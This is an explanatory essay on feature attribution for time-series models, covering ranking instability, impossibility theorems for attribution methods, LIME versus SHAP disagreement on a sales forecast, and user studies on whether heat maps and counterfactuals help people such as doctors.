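If equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, a method that is faithful to each model has to reverse its ranking when the model changes, so it can't be stable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking method can avoid this except by reporting a tie. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They focus on models built from decision trees, so the figure may be different for deep networks. For example, the transformer that Hertel and colleagues retrained had fairly stable Shapley-based scores.

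Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their importance scores. With 25 models, they report, two features swap places less than 1% of the time. The number needed depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the two features' true average scores and the noise $\sigma$ from training:

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the noise is five times the gap, this gives 68 models, which is a lot of computation for a deep network. Averaging would score sensors A and B equally, which is right for someone studying the machine but wrong for an operator who wants to know why the installed network raised an alarm, because that network may use only one of them. Scoring both sensors as a group takes less computation, and the pair gets a score of 4 in all three networks above.

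### From the model to the world

KnowIt's developers want to use trained models to discover knowledge in data, which requires more than a stable ranking. Sensor B's score describes its effect on the network's forecast, not on the machine. If B hangs on the wall beside the machine, warming it with a hairdryer would raise the forecast without changing the machine.

Some attribution methods with "causal" in their name still have this limit. *Explaining Time Series Classification Predictions via Causal Attributions* (2024) uses a generative model to estimate how a classifier's output would change if a segment of the series were different. This is meant to avoid crediting a feature that the classifier ignores but that is correlated with one it uses. The method estimates what causes the classifier's output, so a doctor could not learn from it what causes the disease, even if the estimates were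 perfect.

High scores can still help a researcher decide what to test. The researcher could retrain the network without sensor A, then without sensor B, and then without both. If the error rises only when both are removed, the sensors contain the same useful information, and the researcher can't tell from the data which one matters more. An experiment on the machine could then test whether the temperature causes the fault or only accompanies it.

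A pattern that heat maps highlight in one network may not appear in another, as research on electrocardiograms (ECGs) shows. Deep networks can predict a patient's sex from an ECG, which doctors can't do, so an explanation might teach doctors something new. An earlier study used Grad-CAM, which highlights the areas that most strongly activate a network's later layers, and found that its network focused on the downward slope of the tall spike in each heartbeat. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) applied Grad-CAM to a different network, and the maps didn't consistently highlight that slope.

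The first finding may still be correct, because the new network was right for only 74% of the test recordings and Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. But if a pattern disappears when researchers train another network, they need more evidence before treating it as a fact about hearts.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

A positive score, even an exact one, does not always mean that a higher reading would raise the output, though many users read it that way. Suppose two models forecast the number of visitors to an outdoor pool from the temperature alone. The baseline is 20 °C and today's temperature is 34 °C.

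| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast at 20 °C | 100 | 100 |
| Between 20 and 30 °C | Rises by 10 per degree | Rises by 20 per degree |
| Above 30 °C | Rises by 10 per degree | Falls by 15 per degree |
| Forecast at 34 °C | 240 | 240 |
| **Score of the temperature** | **+140** | **+140** |
| **Effect of one more degree** | **+10** | **−15** |

Temperature is the only input, so any additive method has to give it a score of 140 in both models. The pool's manager therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a hotter day would bring more visitors or fewer.

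Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this problem into a general theorem, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024. It covers methods that are additive and also linear. Linear means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as saying that the two properties can't coexist, which is a mistake.)

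The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The reading can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, in which a model can behave in any way near the current reading and still follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks built with ReLU units are usually flexible enough.

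Now suppose a user tries to tell from the scores whether the output rises or falls as a reading increases. Let the specificity be the user's chance of recognising a rising model, and the sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each in the worst case. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives one half for each, which adds up to the same total. The proof shows that for any score and any behaviour near the reading, some model in the class has both that score and that behaviour. The result also applies to other questions about behaviour near the current input, such as whether the output responds to the reading at all. It can respond even when the score is zero.

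This is a worst-case result, and training on real data may produce simpler models than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues so also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether a user could tell from the scores if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

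None of these datasets was a time series, but *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a related test on a forecasting model. An automated judge was given the SHAP values for a forecast and had to predict whether changing the most influential inputs would make the forecast higher, lower or about the same. It was right 53% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing and 47% for always answering "higher". Adding a written explanation raised the accuracy to 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge's confidence was about the same with and without the explanation, and remained very high when it was wrong.

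### Running the model instead

The scores are still correct despite the theorem. In both pool models, the temperature raised the forecast by 140 compared with a 20 °C day. For a linear model, the scores describe the model's behaviour exactly. For a small enough change in one reading, the plain gradient gives the right answer.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model with different values. The pool's manager can enter 35 °C and read the new forecast. If the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the reading, the chance of detecting a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$ after $n$ random trials is at least

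$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs can change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% requires about 20,000 runs.

Changing a single reading in a time series can create an unrealistic jump, so it usually makes more sense to test a change over a longer period, such as making the whole afternoon two degrees warmer. A modelling library is well suited to this because the user can change the original series and request a new forecast.

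### Two explanations of one sales forecast

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do on the larger of two readings. Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, give a business example. They trained a model to forecast how many deals a Finnish consultancy would close each month, and explained its forecast for December 2018 with LIME and SHAP:

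| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Most important input | Hours that sales staff spent in meetings | Meetings about top clients in November |
| Direction of its effect | Strongly negative | Positive |
| Negative effects among the top five inputs | Two | None |

LIME and SHAP shared only three of their top five inputs, so a sales manager could easily draw different lessons from the two explanations. But the methods measure different things, since LIME approximates the model's behaviour near the current input, while SHAP compares the forecast with forecasts for background data. Sampling error may also have contributed to the difference.

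The manager should therefore decide on the question first. To find out how more meetings would change the forecast, the manager can increase that number and run the model. SHAP with typical months as the background is better for finding out why the December forecast was higher than usual, and averaging the two explanations would not answer either question.

Even a single method can give the same reading different scores in overlapping windows, and all of them can be correct. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023), however, describes such inconsistency as a flaw. A nurse who watches a heat map update every hour may well wonder why last night's blood pressure has become important.

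### Do people understand the model better?

Few studies examine how people use time-series attributions, and even fewer measure whether people make better decisions with them. Explainable AI as a whole has the same problem. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 237 papers that claimed their explanations helped people, but only 128 of them had tested this with people. Many of those tests only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable.

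Saluja and colleagues' user study did not check whether participants understood the forecasts correctly. They divided 60 people, most of them with a university degree, into three groups and showed each person ten sales forecasts. Participants found LIME explanations helpful in 86 of 200 cases and SHAP explanations helpful in 82 of 200. In the group without explanations, participants said they understood the forecast in only 7 of 200 cases. The difference is large, but the groups answered different questions. Participants also rated LIME and SHAP about equally, although the two methods could explain the same forecast quite differently.

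In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured understanding more directly. They showed 200 people artificial time series with highlighted regions, as in an attribution heat map, and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. Participants practised on 20 series with feedback and then classified 20 more without it. Because the researchers had written the AI's rule, they could make 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighting correct, depending on the group.

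Participants did worse with 70% or 55% correct highlighting than with fully correct highlighting. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so a small improvement in an attribution method may make no difference to its users. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted the AI's decisions well above chance, and some of those described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The study had no group without highlighting, so it can't show how much the explanations helped overall. It also deliberately used an unfamiliar task, and experts working with their own data might do better.

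The evidence from doctors is mixed and mostly about trust. Storås and colleagues showed their ECG heat maps to two physicians, who expected the maps to highlight the same part of every heartbeat. But the highlighted areas varied, and neither physician could link them to a consistent feature. Both trusted the network less afterwards and thought the maps were not useful in the clinic. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, however, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP values with generated text increased their trust in an ECG model.

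More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable, and neither study measured whether the doctors made better diagnoses. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a review, concludes that doctors find such explanations "somewhat helpful", mainly as reassurance, but that the explanations rarely change how doctors treat patients.

*Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (2021) recommends attributions only for domain experts and counterfactuals for everyone else. In *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023), Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues say that most attribution plots are hard to interpret even for experts. They built an interactive tool that lets users change a series and see how the model responds. Experts gave feedback during development, but the paper supports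 the tool with three worked examples rather than a controlled comparison.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a user study on data other than time series, compared feature importance scores with two kinds of counterfactual. Only counterfactuals that gave a range of values, instead of a single value, significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation. Whether they would do so for time series is unknown. According to *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), most research on time-series counterfactuals has concentrated on algorithms, and researchers still need to test the counterfactuals with the people who would use them.
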